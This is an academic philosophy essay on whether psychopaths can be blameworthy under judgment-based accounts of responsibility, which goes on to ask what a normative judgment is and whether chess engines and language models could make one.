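The first premise mostly restates the description of the psychopath. Dana Nelkin, Talbert's main critic in this debate, imagines a psychopath who wants a beer and takes this as a reason to rob a 7-11.

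The second premise depends on what the agent knows. *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* (Talbert 2013) distinguishes ignorance of the circumstances from ignorance of morality. A doctor who does not know that a drug will harm her patient expresses no judgment about the harm. Some parents who forget a child in a hot car may have cared about the child as much as anyone should. But when someone knows what will happen and goes ahead, we can usually attribute to him some view of how much it matters, even if he has not put it into words.

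Talbert uses the same distinction to answer Levy's example of the plants. The rose-picker doesn't know that she is causing pain, so the example only shows that ignorance of the circumstances excuses. To test whether moral ignorance excuses, we have to imagine someone who knows that the rose will be in severe pain and thinks that its pain doesn't matter. Talbert holds that this person is blameworthy, even if it isn't his fault that he thinks the pain doesn't matter.

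People can knowingly cause pain and still give it weight. A dentist knows that the drill will hurt and judges only that the pain is not a decisive reason to stop. A woman who injures an attacker in self-defence overrides his objections, and most of us think she is right to. Talbert accepts that we blame people only for judgments we disagree with, and that we may blame them less as the disagreement narrows. He thinks this is why Robert E. Lee's admirers insist that Lee led Confederate troops out of loyalty to Virginia. They would find it much harder to excuse him if he had acted solely out of racial hatred and a wish to preserve slavery. The psychopath is an extreme case, because he never gives other people's pain any weight.

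Talbert's main example for the third premise is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has misplaced, hoping to ruin George's firm and see George in court for fraud. Suppose that Potter sincerely thinks this is permissible and that nothing in his outlook gives him a reason to reconsider. Levy argues that we then cannot reasonably expect him to act differently, and so cannot fairly blame him. Talbert grants that we can't expect it, but argues that Potter is still blameworthy. A compulsion excuses someone because it prevents his behaviour from expressing his judgments, and Potter has no compulsion. He does exactly what he wants for reasons he endorses, and one of those reasons is that it will harm George. George could not accept this as unobjectionable without conceding that his own welfare doesn't matter.

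Talbert says that the reasons most important for blame are those the victim and her sympathisers recognise. This seems to imply that people could become blameworthy merely because somebody disagrees with them. The attacker presumably disagrees with the woman who defended herself, and he may resent her. Talbert replies that his resentment is unreasonable by our standards, but the attacker could say that our approval of her is unreasonable by his. The third premise needs the stronger claim, which Talbert also accepts, that George really does deserve better from Potter.

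Scanlon had already reached the same verdict about psychopaths, on much the same grounds, in *What We Owe to Each Other*.

### Three positions on the psychopath

Watson and Nelkin each reject a different premise. In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Watson accepts that the psychopath can reflect on what he does and endorse it, so he is cruel and not merely dangerous, and his cruelty is attributable to him. But holding someone accountable means making moral demands of him, and Watson thinks this is unintelligible if the person has no capacity for mutual recognition. He therefore rejects the fourth premise. Talbert, Scanlon and Smith hold that anyone who is cruel in this sense is also open to resentment, which is why Talbert calls their view "unified".

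In "Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility" (2015), Nelkin argues that the psychopath is not even cruel. She rejects the third premise because she denies that his judgments amount to disrespect. Without disrespect there is nothing to resent, and the psychopath is responsible in neither of Watson's two senses.

Nelkin does agree with Watson that a person can be responsible in one sense but not the other. In a review of the paper for the online journal Jotwell, Kimberly Ferzan explains how Nelkin applies the two senses to a slave owner who cannot grasp the demands that his slaves make on him. Unlike the psychopath, he has a general capacity to appreciate moral demands, so his wrongs are attributable to him and reflect badly on his character. But he is not accountable for them, because he cannot grasp these particular demands. Critics of Watson's distinction find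 this hard to believe, since the slaves would surely hold him accountable as well as think him a bad man.

### Blame as protest

Watson's objection rests on resentment being, at least in an incipient form, a communication. Macnamara sets out the reasoning in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*. A morally responsible agent must be someone whom it makes sense to blame. To resent someone is to address him and seek a sincere acknowledgment of fault, typically guilt followed by an apology. Only someone capable of guilt can give this acknowledgment, and guilt requires moral competence, so moral responsibility requires it too.

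Talbert denies that blame always seeks an answer from the wrongdoer. In a 2008 passage that Macnamara quotes, he considers how prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp must have blamed their murderers. Their condemnation still had a point when it failed to move hardened executioners. Talbert finds it strange to suppose that the prisoners' blame was appropriate only because of the remote possibility that an executioner could have come to see his crimes for what they were.

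Talbert (2012), in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, therefore distinguishes two forms of blame. Sometimes we demand contrition or reform, as Watson says. At other times we protest, and Talbert draws on Bernard Boxill's work on protest and self-respect to explain this form. Someone may protest against an injustice to affirm her own moral standing, even if she has no hope of converting those who commit it. Bernard Williams compared blame to advice given after the event, and advising someone to do what he cannot bring himself to do is useless. But when George says that Potter ought not to have kept the money, he may be stating what he deserved from Potter, which doesn't depend on whether Potter could have taken the advice.

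Watson answers that the executioner and the psychopath are out of reach in different ways. A Nazi or a mafioso sometimes returns to morality, because he has always cared about some people and some values and can extend that concern to others. The psychopath has no such concern to extend. Macnamara adds that the trouble with blaming a psychopath is that he is the wrong sort of participant, as a donkey would be if someone made it a promise. His failure to respond is only a symptom of this.

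Macnamara also thinks it doesn't matter what the blamer is trying to achieve. A stapler that props open a door still has the function of fastening paper. She argues that resentment likewise has the function of evoking guilt, because past resentment evoked guilt. That guilt helped repair relationships and hold moral communities together, which partly explains why people still feel resentment today. If she is right, resentment is always addressed to the wrongdoer, even when the person who resents him has given up on him.

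But an emotion can be fitting even when it cannot fulfil its function. Fear presumably exists because it helped people to escape danger, yet a passenger in a falling lift is right to be afraid. Macnamara comes close to granting this when she discusses the dead. On her view, blaming them goes wrong in one respect because they cannot acknowledge anything, but it can still accurately represent the ill will they showed while they were alive.

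Blaming the psychopath might be accurate in the same way if he too shows ill will. We can't establish that he does by appealing to protest, since people can shout at a flood or a machine, and protest makes sense only if there is an insult to protest. So Talbert's reply to Watson succeeds only if he can also answer Nelkin.

### Psychlops

Nelkin accepts that the psychopath fails to respect people, but she sees "a considerable gap" between failing to respect someone and disrespecting them. She illustrates the gap with Psychlops, a simple creature that Watson invented. Psychlops can judge that something's flavour is a reason to eat it, and that an act is worth doing if it leads to a tasty meal. It can make no other practical judgments except those that follow from these. If it eats you, its act in a sense implies that your death doesn't matter. Watson thinks Psychlops is ferocious but too simple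 for malice.

Psychlops is an awkward case for the argument as stated above. It makes judgments about reasons and acts on them. If it also foresees that eating you will kill you, then by the second premise it judges that your death doesn't count against eating you. That judgment is badly mistaken, but it would be silly to resent Psychlops. The first premise must therefore require more than an ability to make a few judgments about reasons.

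Talbert agrees, and he takes the extra requirement from Watson. Human psychopaths are our colleagues, relatives and competitors, and their attitudes affect the quality of those relationships. Their reasoning has breadth, because they weigh many kinds of reasons, as other people do. It also has depth, because a psychopath can reflectively endorse the pain he causes and can oppose your aims simply because they are yours. Talbert had already made a similar point about a wild animal that injures George. Animals may be sensitive to some reasons, but he thinks we cannot meaningfully attribute to them the judgment that George's injuries don't matter, because evaluative judgments do not inform their behaviour richly or generally enough.

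Nelkin replies that the psychopath still has no more capacity than Psychlops to see other people's interests as giving him reasons, so it isn't clear to her that he can show more ill will. Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) goes further, arguing that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the kind of content that would justify full-blown blame.

Talbert compares two people who knowingly injure you to help them get something they want. Neither considers whether this is justified. The first could have recognised that it was wrong, and might have done so in other circumstances, while the second is a psychopath who couldn't have. Both foresaw the same injury and acted for the same reasons. Talbert doesn't see how an ability that the first person never used could make it fitting to resent only her.

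### The pro-social psychopath

Nelkin's next argument, which Ferzan found the most compelling in the paper, starts with kindness. A man with no moral understanding might like beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing people enjoy themselves. He might even enjoy giving them a good time, but he would do it because he likes it, without taking their interests as reasons. Nelkin says we would not call him kind, because kindness involves doing something for another person's sake.

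If cruelty and kindness are symmetrical, enjoying causing pain isn't enough to make someone cruel. He must also judge, for instance, that his victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to refrain, and the psychopath cannot make such a judgment. Nelkin admits that she isn't sure what in cruelty would correspond to acting for someone's sake in kindness.

Talbert accepts the symmetry but disputes the verdict about kindness. He points out that Nelkin makes her character rather seedy, and imagines one who prefers poetry, opera and good wine, and enjoys giving others these pleasures. This man is at least amiable. If a stranger helps you and says it was his pleasure, you can believe him and still be grateful. Talbert concludes that the pro-social psychopath is close enough to kind to warrant something like gratitude, and that the ordinary psychopath is close enough to cruel to warrant something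 like resentment.

I doubt that the gratitude would last once you knew him better. Suppose he takes you to the opera, gets bored at the interval and drives home without you. His attitude to you has not changed during the evening. He never treated your interests as a reason to act, and until the interval he happened to enjoy what was good for you. Talbert also says that this man's virtue lies in a natural attraction to good things, which involves no judgments about duties or claims. This amounts to praising him for what he likes, which seems to fit a desire-based account better than Talbert's own.

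Talbert could instead have denied the symmetry. On a judgment-based account, it is plausible that kindness requires treating someone's interests as a reason, while giving them no weight is already a fault, as it was in the commuter who stepped on your foot to reach the door. Both psychopaths would then have the same fault, though one would do more damage because of it. Nelkin would no doubt reply that this fault is only a lack of respect. But that reply repeats the distinction she started with, so the comparison with kindness does little to support the distinction.

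### What resentment represents

Talbert's second reply concerns resentment itself. Fear represents something as dangerous, and it is fitting if the thing is dangerous. Resentment presumably represents someone as having wronged me. If it also represents him as having been able to recognise the moral reasons against what he did, it is never fitting when directed at a psychopath. But perhaps it represents only that he intentionally and unjustifiably treated me in a way I did not deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. Talbert finds this simpler account plausible.

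Talbert adds that not much would be lost if he were wrong. We could still feel a closely related emotion toward a generally rational agent who has deliberately and unjustifiably set himself against our interests. Feeling and expressing that emotion would be very similar to morally blaming him.

Talbert concedes more with this fallback than he suggests, because some of his opponents can accept it. Ramirez denies that psychopaths are morally responsible, but he thinks that their choices can express hateful or contemptible values, and so leave them open to attitudes such as hatred and scorn. He and Talbert would then mostly disagree about whether to call these attitudes moral blame. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) no longer sees any point in arguing about what blame really is, and instead asks of each reaction what would make it appropriate. On that approach, it might be fitting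 to despise the psychopath and stop trusting him, but a mistake to demand remorse from him.

### Capacity and actual understanding

In his third reply, Talbert argues that Nelkin's reasoning would excuse far more people than she intends. Nelkin contrasts the psychopath's insensitivity with indifference, which she thinks requires being aware of a moral consideration and still not caring about it. She attributes this indifference to people capable of moral understanding.

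But someone can have the capacity for moral understanding without exercising it. Talbert distinguishes a wrongdoer who sees that your suffering matters and ignores it from one who could have seen this but didn't. Only the first knowingly rejects a moral consideration, because the second is as unaware of it as the psychopath is. If ill will requires a knowing rejection, blameworthiness requires actual moral understanding, not just the capacity for it.

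Many ordinary wrongdoers would then escape serious blame. Gideon Rosen reached a similar conclusion in 2004, arguing that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance is his own fault, and that this fault must go back to some occasion when he knowingly did wrong. Since we can rarely be confident of such an occasion, Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy. William FitzPatrick tried to narrow this conclusion by also blaming people who could reasonably have been expected to correct their ignorance. He introduced Mr Potter into the debate as a man who had every opportunity to reflect but was too arrogant and dogmatic to do so. Talbert doubts that this helps, because a man with those vices will see no reason to reflect.

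Nelkin could instead answer that the capacity for moral understanding matters because it gives someone a chance to avoid the wrong, and it may be unfair to resent a person who had no such chance. I think this is the better defence of moral competence. However, it concerns only fairness and doesn't change what the psychopath's act means. If Nelkin relied on it alone, she would have no reason to deny that he is cruel, and her position would become the same as Watson's.

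### A threshold or a difference of degree

Talbert needs breadth and depth of reasoning to exclude Psychlops from blameworthiness, but he doesn't say how much of either is enough. We could give Psychlops an interest in warmth, then in shelter, then in storing food and driving off rivals. Each addition broadens its reasoning a little, but no single one seems to turn its ferocity into contempt. If breadth is all that matters, blameworthiness should increase gradually with each addition, and an AI system that weighs a moderate range of considerations might be slightly blameworthy.

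Depth looks more like a threshold. To oppose someone's aims because they are his, you have to recognise that he has aims, and Psychlops can't take that into account. But many of the acts for which Talbert wants to blame people don't involve this ability. The psychopath who robs a shop for beer money wants a beer and ignores the rest; he isn't opposing the shopkeeper's aims as such. If his ability to oppose other people's aims matters even when he doesn't use it, then an unused capacity can affect what an act expresses. Talbert rejected that possibility when the capacity was for moral understanding.

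Talbert might reply that what we can infer from an agent's omission depends on the range of things the agent considers. If a man weighs his own pain, the police and next month's rent but gives no weight to the shopkeeper's pain, we can infer something from that omission. We can infer much less in the case of Psychlops, which never weighs anything but food. This suggests a more definite requirement, though Talbert doesn't state it. An agent dismisses a consideration only if it can take that consideration into account when deciding what to do. The psychopath meets this requirement because he can take the shopkeeper's pain into account when her screams might bring the neighbours. Nelkin would say that he is then giving weight only to the neighbours.

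## What counts as a normative judgment

Talbert attributes to the psychopath who robs a shop in his example the judgment that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason to stop, even if the psychopath never says this to himself. Smith similarly looks for a judgment behind a forgotten birthday. Whether they are right and which machines could make normative judgments both depend on what kind of state a normative judgment is.

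### Scanlon's four-place relation

Scanlon gives his most exact analysis of reasons in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). Russell, in a review with the same title, explains that on Scanlon's view a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something, such as an action, a belief or a feeling. For example, footprints in the sand are a reason to believe that someone has recently walked there. Scanlon treats "is a reason for" as a relation with four places, R(p, x, c, a), which holds when the fact p is a reason for a person x in circumstances c to do a.

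In the example of the AI assistant looking for a meeting room, p is the fact that another team has reserved the room, x is the assistant, c is an ordinary working day, and a is leaving the reservation alone. The assistant makes a normative judgment if it judges that p is a reason for x to do a in c. It also makes one if it judges that p is not such a reason, because it then gives the reservation no weight. The circumstances matter because the reservation might not be a reason if the other team had gone home.

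The assistant could know about the reservation without making a normative judgment. It could predict that the other team would be annoyed and leave the room alone out of something like habit, without taking the reservation to count in favour of doing so. Scanlon doesn't think anyone can define "counts in favour" in other terms, so his analysis specifies what a normative judgment is about but is less help in recognising one.

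The formula brings out the difference between failing to judge that your pain is a reason and judging that it is not one. A newborn who kicks you hasn't judged either way whether your pain is a reason to keep still. Nelkin could say the same of the psychopath. To blame him on Talbert's grounds, we need some basis for thinking that he has taken a view of your pain and doesn't merely lack one.

Scanlon also distinguishes pure from mixed normative claims. A pure claim is that anyone in a certain situation would have a certain reason, for example that anyone has a reason to avoid what would hurt her. A mixed claim also depends on facts. For example, the claim that you have a reason not to slide your hand along a sharp knife depends on that pure claim and on the fact that doing so would hurt you. Levy's rose-picker is wrong only about the facts and so reaches a false mixed claim, while the psychopath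 is wrong about the pure claim that other people's pain gives him a reason. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would blame only the psychopath. They need to find a normative mistake before they blame someone, and a harmful result isn't enough to show one because it could also come from a factual mistake.

### Judgments that people do not know they make

On Smith's reading, Shoemaker thinks it makes sense to demand that someone justify an attitude only if she is aware of the judgment in it and endorses that judgment. Smith thinks people can take something as a reason without being aware of it, and that these "takings" or "seemings" can even oppose what they consciously think. A woman may hold egalitarian views and still find herself taking someone's race as a reason not to trust or hire that person. Smith thinks we can still ask her to justify her distrust.

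The example also supports Smith's reply to Haidt that a quick intuition may itself contain an evaluation. The biased egalitarian seems to have both a quick distrust and a considered belief in equality, which Haidt's theory distinguishes.

A more familiar kind of tacit belief cannot serve the same purpose. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, observe that you had presumably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would have agreed at once that he was not, because it follows easily from things you already believed. An honest psychopath might hold his view of the shopkeeper's pain in this way, and tell you if you asked. The biased egalitarian, however, would sincerely deny that race is a reason for distrust.

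One way to make sense of her case is that an attitude can commit someone to a judgment. Hubbs finds this idea in Smith's earlier work, where she describes a conflict between the judgments a person explicitly makes and those that her attitude entails. On this reading, the man who fears spiders is committed to their being dangerous, whether or not he separately thinks so. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, because an agent that can distrust someone on account of her race needs no further state to count as having judged.

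But not every reaction is an attitude that commits a person to something. A man who jumps at a loud bang may not have treated anything as a reason. To distinguish his reaction from the egalitarian's, we need to know more about how judgments work.

### Beliefs or plans

Scanlon holds that normative judgments are beliefs, and so can be true or false. The obvious objection is that normative judgments move people to act, while ordinary beliefs don't seem to. A woman convinced that she ought to phone her brother will usually feel some inclination to do it, but her belief that he lives in Leeds doesn't by itself incline her to phone him.

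*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* sets out the two standard positions on how normative judgments relate to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who genuinely makes a normative judgment is necessarily motivated to act on it. Externalists think that a person can make one and not be motivated at all.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard starts from the connection between normative judgments and action. He first explained these judgments as states of accepting norms, and later as something like plans. In *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, Gibbard (2009) recalls his slogan that "oughts or musts are plans", on which believing that I must leave at noon amounts to planning to leave at noon. He admits that this is too simple, because someone can believe "Either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" without having decided whether to leave. He therefore proposes that a normative belief is a restriction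 on which beliefs and plans a person may combine. Accepting the sentence about noon means ruling out the combination of believing that noon has come and rejecting a plan to leave.

Scanlon objects that a plan has no authority over anyone who doesn't share it. If you advise me to see a doctor and your advice only expresses your plan for my situation, I can answer "So what?" Russell adds that a person's most basic plans could be mistaken, which is hard to make sense of if there is nothing beyond plans for them to be mistaken about. Gibbard thinks his restrictions can count as beliefs, since people can state them, disagree about them and call them true or false.

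Neither Scanlon nor Gibbard thinks that people always do what they judge they must. Scanlon imagines someone who dreads the results of a biopsy, firmly believes he must call the doctor this instant, and doesn't call. Gibbard suggests that human beings have a "normative control system", which produces plans but can be overwhelmed by dread, appetite or embarrassment. An alcoholic who gets drunk every Saturday may in this sense plan to stay sober, even though he knows he won't. In Scanlon's view, people like this are irrational. Russell compares a rational person to someone who loves chocolate. If the chocolate lover thinks that something is chocolate, she will usually want to eat it, and if the rational person thinks that something is a reason to act, it will usually move her.

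Kurth (2018), in *Being realistic about motivation*, objects that this describes rational people without explaining their state of mind. Beliefs about arithmetic don't move anyone to act, so we need to know why beliefs about reasons would. Kurth tries to help by borrowing from theories of emotion that treat fear of a snarling dog as a particular way of seeing it, much as someone can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck rather than a rabbit. Such a state can be accurate or inaccurate, and it can also prepare a person to act. The idea would suit Smith's "seemings" rather well, though Kurth uses it only on Scanlon's behalf. Kurth concludes that it still doesn't fully explain why failing to act on one's judgment is irrational.

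We can ask whether a machine makes normative judgments without settling this dispute. Gibbard identifies these judgments by their role in thought and action, and he concedes that those who side with Scanlon could adopt his account of that role. He thinks they would still have to explain what makes a belief about reasons intelligible, but that question applies to people as much as to machines. On either view, normative judgments normally influence what someone does. An externalist would allow a judgment that had no influence, but such a judgment could not make anyone blameworthy for her conduct, because her conduct would not express it.

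*Are all normative judgements desire-like?* argues that judgments about what other people should do don't seem to motivate the person making them, which limits the connection between normative judgment and action. A historian can judge that a general had good reason to retreat without being moved to do anything. Scanlon's relation allows for this, because x need not be the person making the judgment. So an AI system that gives sound advice about other people's reasons may never have used a judgment about reasons to guide its own conduct.

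### What it takes to have a belief

If normative judgments are beliefs, or share most of their features, it also matters what beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several accounts, three of which have noticeably different implications for whether machines could have beliefs.

According to representationalists, someone believes that it is raining if she has an inner representation with that content and it plays the right part in her thinking. For instance, she must be able to use it when she draws conclusions or decides what to wear. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes this as probably the dominant model in recent philosophy. To apply it to a machine, we would have to examine the machine's internal workings.

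Dispositionalists think that the internal arrangements matter only because of what they lead someone to do, and on some versions to think and feel. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Even a single belief involves varied dispositions. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who says that believing the ice is thin includes telling people so, but also skating warily, shuddering and imagining disasters.

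Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that an observer can best make sense of by attributing beliefs. Daniel Dennett, the best-known of them, accepted that a chess-playing machine could therefore have beliefs, which many people find hard to accept. If the machine is too complicated to predict from its program, but we can predict it fairly well by supposing that it wants to protect its queen and believes you won't give up a rook for a pawn, then on his view it has beliefs.

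Many philosophers in all three camps are also functionalists, who identify a belief by its typical causes and effects. Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide these into input conditions (how beliefs arise and change), output conditions (the actions they lead to), and internal role conditions (how they interact with other mental states). They report that philosophers long counted chess computers and thermostats as believers only in a derivative sense, unless those philosophers were sufficiently dispositionalist about belief. This position is harder to maintain for language models, because their internal representations may be complex enough to satisfy more demanding theories.

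Philosophers also disagree about whether judging anything at all requires being subject to norms of reasoning. On views like Donald Davidson's, the content of a belief depends partly on when it would be reasonable to form it. David Papineau argues against this kind of view in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999). He describes an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because the truth would upset him. The man has a belief about his risk, but Papineau doesn't find it obvious that neglecting the evidence is improper. Papineau also thinks that views like Davidson's have trouble with animals and children. If he is right, we can't conclude that a machine makes no judgments just because no norms of reasoning apply to it. To make normative judgments, though, the machine would still need to make judgments about reasons, not just hold beliefs like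 the man's about his risk.

### Five tests

We can combine the requirements for normative judgment in these debates into five tests for whether an agent has made one, though nobody in the debates offers such a checklist.

1. **Content.** The agent takes some consideration to count for or against an action or attitude, or to have no weight.
2. **Inference.** This state combines with the agent's other attitudes to produce new conclusions, and conflicts with some of them.
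3. **Revision.** The state tends to change when the agent meets good reasons against it.
4. **Guidance.** Where the state concerns the agent's own options, it tends to affect what the agent does.
5. **Ownership.** The state belongs to the agent whose conduct we are judging.

The content test comes from Scanlon's relation. The inference test combines the internal role conditions for belief with Gibbard's idea that accepting a normative claim rules out certain combinations of belief and plan. Revision is an input condition, and it also made attitudes judgment-sensitive in Scanlon's earlier work. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers go further and hold that having a belief entails being able to update it rationally. Scanlon and Gibbard come closest to agreeing on guidance.

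We can start from the idea in Smith's dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, that a mental state is our own if it is connected in the right way to our underlying judgments. We then need to know how tight this connection must be. Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle think our beliefs are our own because we can form them directly on the basis of reasons. If I reach a conclusion by reasoning but then have to do something more to make myself believe it, I am only controlling my mind from outside.

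Gertler disagrees in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, using the example of a character called Diane. Arguments against free will have convinced Diane that nobody deserves blame, but when she sees an oil executive leave his SUV, she scratches it with her keys and thinks "he's got it coming!" She recognises that her attitude persists despite her reasons against it, so she takes up mindfulness meditation and in time stops feeling indignant. Although meditation is not reasoning, Gertler argues that Diane is responsible for her resulting attitude and that it is truly hers.

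If Gertler is right, an attitude can pass the revision and ownership tests even though reasons changed it only indirectly. But Diane chose the treatment herself, because of what she had concluded. If a friend had secretly hypnotised her out of her indignation, the new attitude might match her reasons equally well, but Gertler's argument would not show that it was hers.

### A chess engine

A simple chess engine looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. It might count a queen as nine and a pawn as one, and deduct points for an exposed king. It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Suppose you attack its queen and it moves the queen away.

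The engine easily passes the guidance test, since its scores fully determine its moves. It also passes the content test on a generous reading, because a threat to the queen affects the choice of move as a reason should. A stricter reader would say that the engine only adds up numbers. It can't represent the difference between scoring a move highly and there being good reason to play it, so it could never question whether a queen is worth nine points.

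The engine can revise its conclusion about what to do in a position, but not the points it gives to queens and pawns, which serve as its pure claims in Scanlon's sense. If searching further ahead shows that saving the queen allows checkmate, the engine will choose another move. However many games it loses, the points will stay the same unless a programmer changes them.

Inference and ownership are harder for the chess engine to satisfy. Its scores combine to produce new conclusions within chess, but they connect with nothing outside the board, so the engine has no view about whether to let a child win. Ownership is difficult because the engine has no other commitments that a score could fit or conflict with. Saying that the scores trivially belong to the engine because it has nothing else seems to miss what Smith meant by calling a state ours.

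Even if we called the engine's scores normative judgments, it would not obviously have judged anything objectionable. It ignores your feelings when it beats you, but, like the newborn baby and Psychlops, it can't take them into account for any purpose.

### A biased egalitarian

Schwitzgebel describes a philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment, and the bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent than she would for a white one.

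Juliet's bias can count as a normative judgment even though it concerns a matter of fact, how clever people are, because Scanlon's relation also covers reasons for beliefs and feelings. If Juliet takes a student's race as a reason to expect less of her, that is a normative judgment in the required sense, and it is close to Smith's example of distrust. The bias also clearly guides Juliet's conduct.

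Juliet's implicit bias does less well on inference and revision. She knows the evidence for equality, but it has not removed her bias. Levy calls such biases "patchy endorsements" because they respond to evidence and affect other attitudes only in some cases. *Implicit bias and moral responsibility* contrasts them with the skill of a great tennis player, who adjusts to the surface, the opponent and the weather without being aware of everything she is adjusting to. Implicit attitudes systematically fail to respond to broad classes of reasons.

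However, low responsiveness to evidence may not disqualify implicit attitudes. *A patchier picture still* argues that many of them do respond to evidence, and that at least some ordinary beliefs respond less well. Political beliefs are a plausible example. Juliet eventually becomes convinced that a particular black applicant is intelligent, which would be unlikely if her attitude were a mere reflex.

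Philosophers disagree most about the ownership test. If belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to argument, as Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold, then Juliet believes in equality and her bias is not a belief. Gendler calls it an "alief", an automatic response that can run against belief. Hubbs thinks this notion explains nothing, and that people are answerable in many of the cases for which Gendler introduced it. In UMBC's *Evelyn Barker Memorial Lecture* (2016), Smith argued that many implicit biases involve "exercises of evaluative agency" even though people are unaware of them and cannot control them. After considering accounts of racism based on belief, behaviour and feeling in *Am I a racist?*, Levy takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that none of them justifies calling people like Juliet racist.

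Schwitzgebel thinks that having a belief means having many dispositions, and that Juliet has about half of those that go with believing in equality. He therefore finds it too neat to say, as other philosophers variously do, that she believes in inequality, shifts between the two beliefs, or holds both at once. We can say she believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but it would be fair for one black student to say she doesn't when advising another on whether to take her class. Our responses to her are also divided, since we can praise her judgment of the evidence but not her egalitarian convictions.

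If this is right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone has made a normative judgment, and a judgment-based account would have to allow that a person can be partly blameworthy for a bias because she only partly holds it. This would matter for any system whose statements about what is important don't match its conduct. In *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?*, Holroyd assesses five models, including Schwitzgebel's, Levy's and Gendler's, and finds that none captures what is morally significant about implicit bias.

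### Thin and thick readings

We can apply the five tests more or less strictly. On a thin reading, an agent makes a normative judgment if some fact regularly affects what it does in the way a reason would, and we can usefully describe the agent as treating that fact as a reason. Juliet, the thoughtless commuter and the psychopath all pass, but so does the chess engine, and perhaps a thermostat that turns on the heating because the room is cold. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert would then have to say that extremely simple machines make normative judgments, and explain in some other way why nobody should blame those machines.

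A thick reading excludes these machines by adding requirements. Kurth's account of Scanlon's perfectly rational agent suggests what they might be. Such an agent weighs a consideration against others, compares the available courses of action, and can defend her conclusion if someone challenges it. Perhaps she must also be aware of her judgment and ready to give it up when the evidence goes against it. The chess engine does little of this, but people often do little of it too. The commuter didn't weigh your pain against his hurry before he stepped on your foot. Juliet can't defend her bias because she rejects it. If normative judgments had to be thick, much everyday callousness and prejudice wouldn't express any, and on the judgment-based account people wouldn't be blameworthy for the unreflective wrongdoing that Smith designed her view to cover.

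A point in between may be hard to justify. Fred Dretske faced a similar problem about belief. He thought that to have beliefs, a creature needs an integrated set of representations, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide its behaviour. This excludes bacteria that steer by internal magnets. According to the encyclopedia, he regarded exactly how rich the set must be as a dispute about terminology. Treating the boundary as a matter of terminology may be acceptable when deciding whether a frog has beliefs, but it is much harder to accept if the same boundary decides whether someone deserves blame.

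A more promising approach is to apply the tests to both the agent and the particular state, but require much less of the state. Juliet can reason about what counts in favour of what, draw conclusions across her whole life and change her mind, and the chess engine can't. Her bias would count as a normative judgment because she has these abilities and the bias is at least somewhat sensitive to them.

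The second half of that condition is needed because the woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder also reasons well in general. If her fear of the door handle differs from Juliet's bias, the difference would have to lie in how far each woman's state responds to the rest of what she thinks. The approach also brings back Talbert's difficulty about unused capacities, because it makes what an act expresses depend partly on abilities the agent didn't use at the time.

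## Arguments that machines cannot make normative judgments

Many philosophers think that no machine could make a normative judgment, however well it behaved. Some hold that machines only follow rules, or that they handle symbols without understanding them. Others argue that machines feel nothing, or have no lives in which a decision could matter. But most of these philosophers were writing about moral judgment or moral agency, and Scanlon, Smith and Talbert require less for blameworthiness. On their view, the psychopath makes normative judgments without understanding morality. So an argument might show that machines can't be moral agents and still leave open whether a machine could make a normative judgment, such as that your pain is no reason to stop.

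### Rules and examples

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human in control. They wanted an objection that better engineering could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
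2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise they draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct was, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck us as wrong. Véliz (2021) gives an example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might instruct it not to make them cry. But vaccinations make children cry, so the programmer adds an exception, and will have to keep adding more because crying is only a proxy for suffering.

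The first premise depends on how people write programs. Purves and his co-authors cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, who held that a computer needs a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge in human decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a programmer can instead have the machine infer its own principles from many sample cases. That reply was speculative in 2015, but developers now make language models this way, without writing down, for example, when another team's room reservation matters.

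A defender of the argument could answer that a trained model runs step by step, so any moral outlook it has is codified in its weights. But the steps are multiplications and additions, and a list of them is not a moral code. McDowell denied that anyone could state rules in moral terms and apply them without already having good judgment. If an exact lower-level description were enough to rule out judgment, a complete physical description of the brain would rule it out in people.

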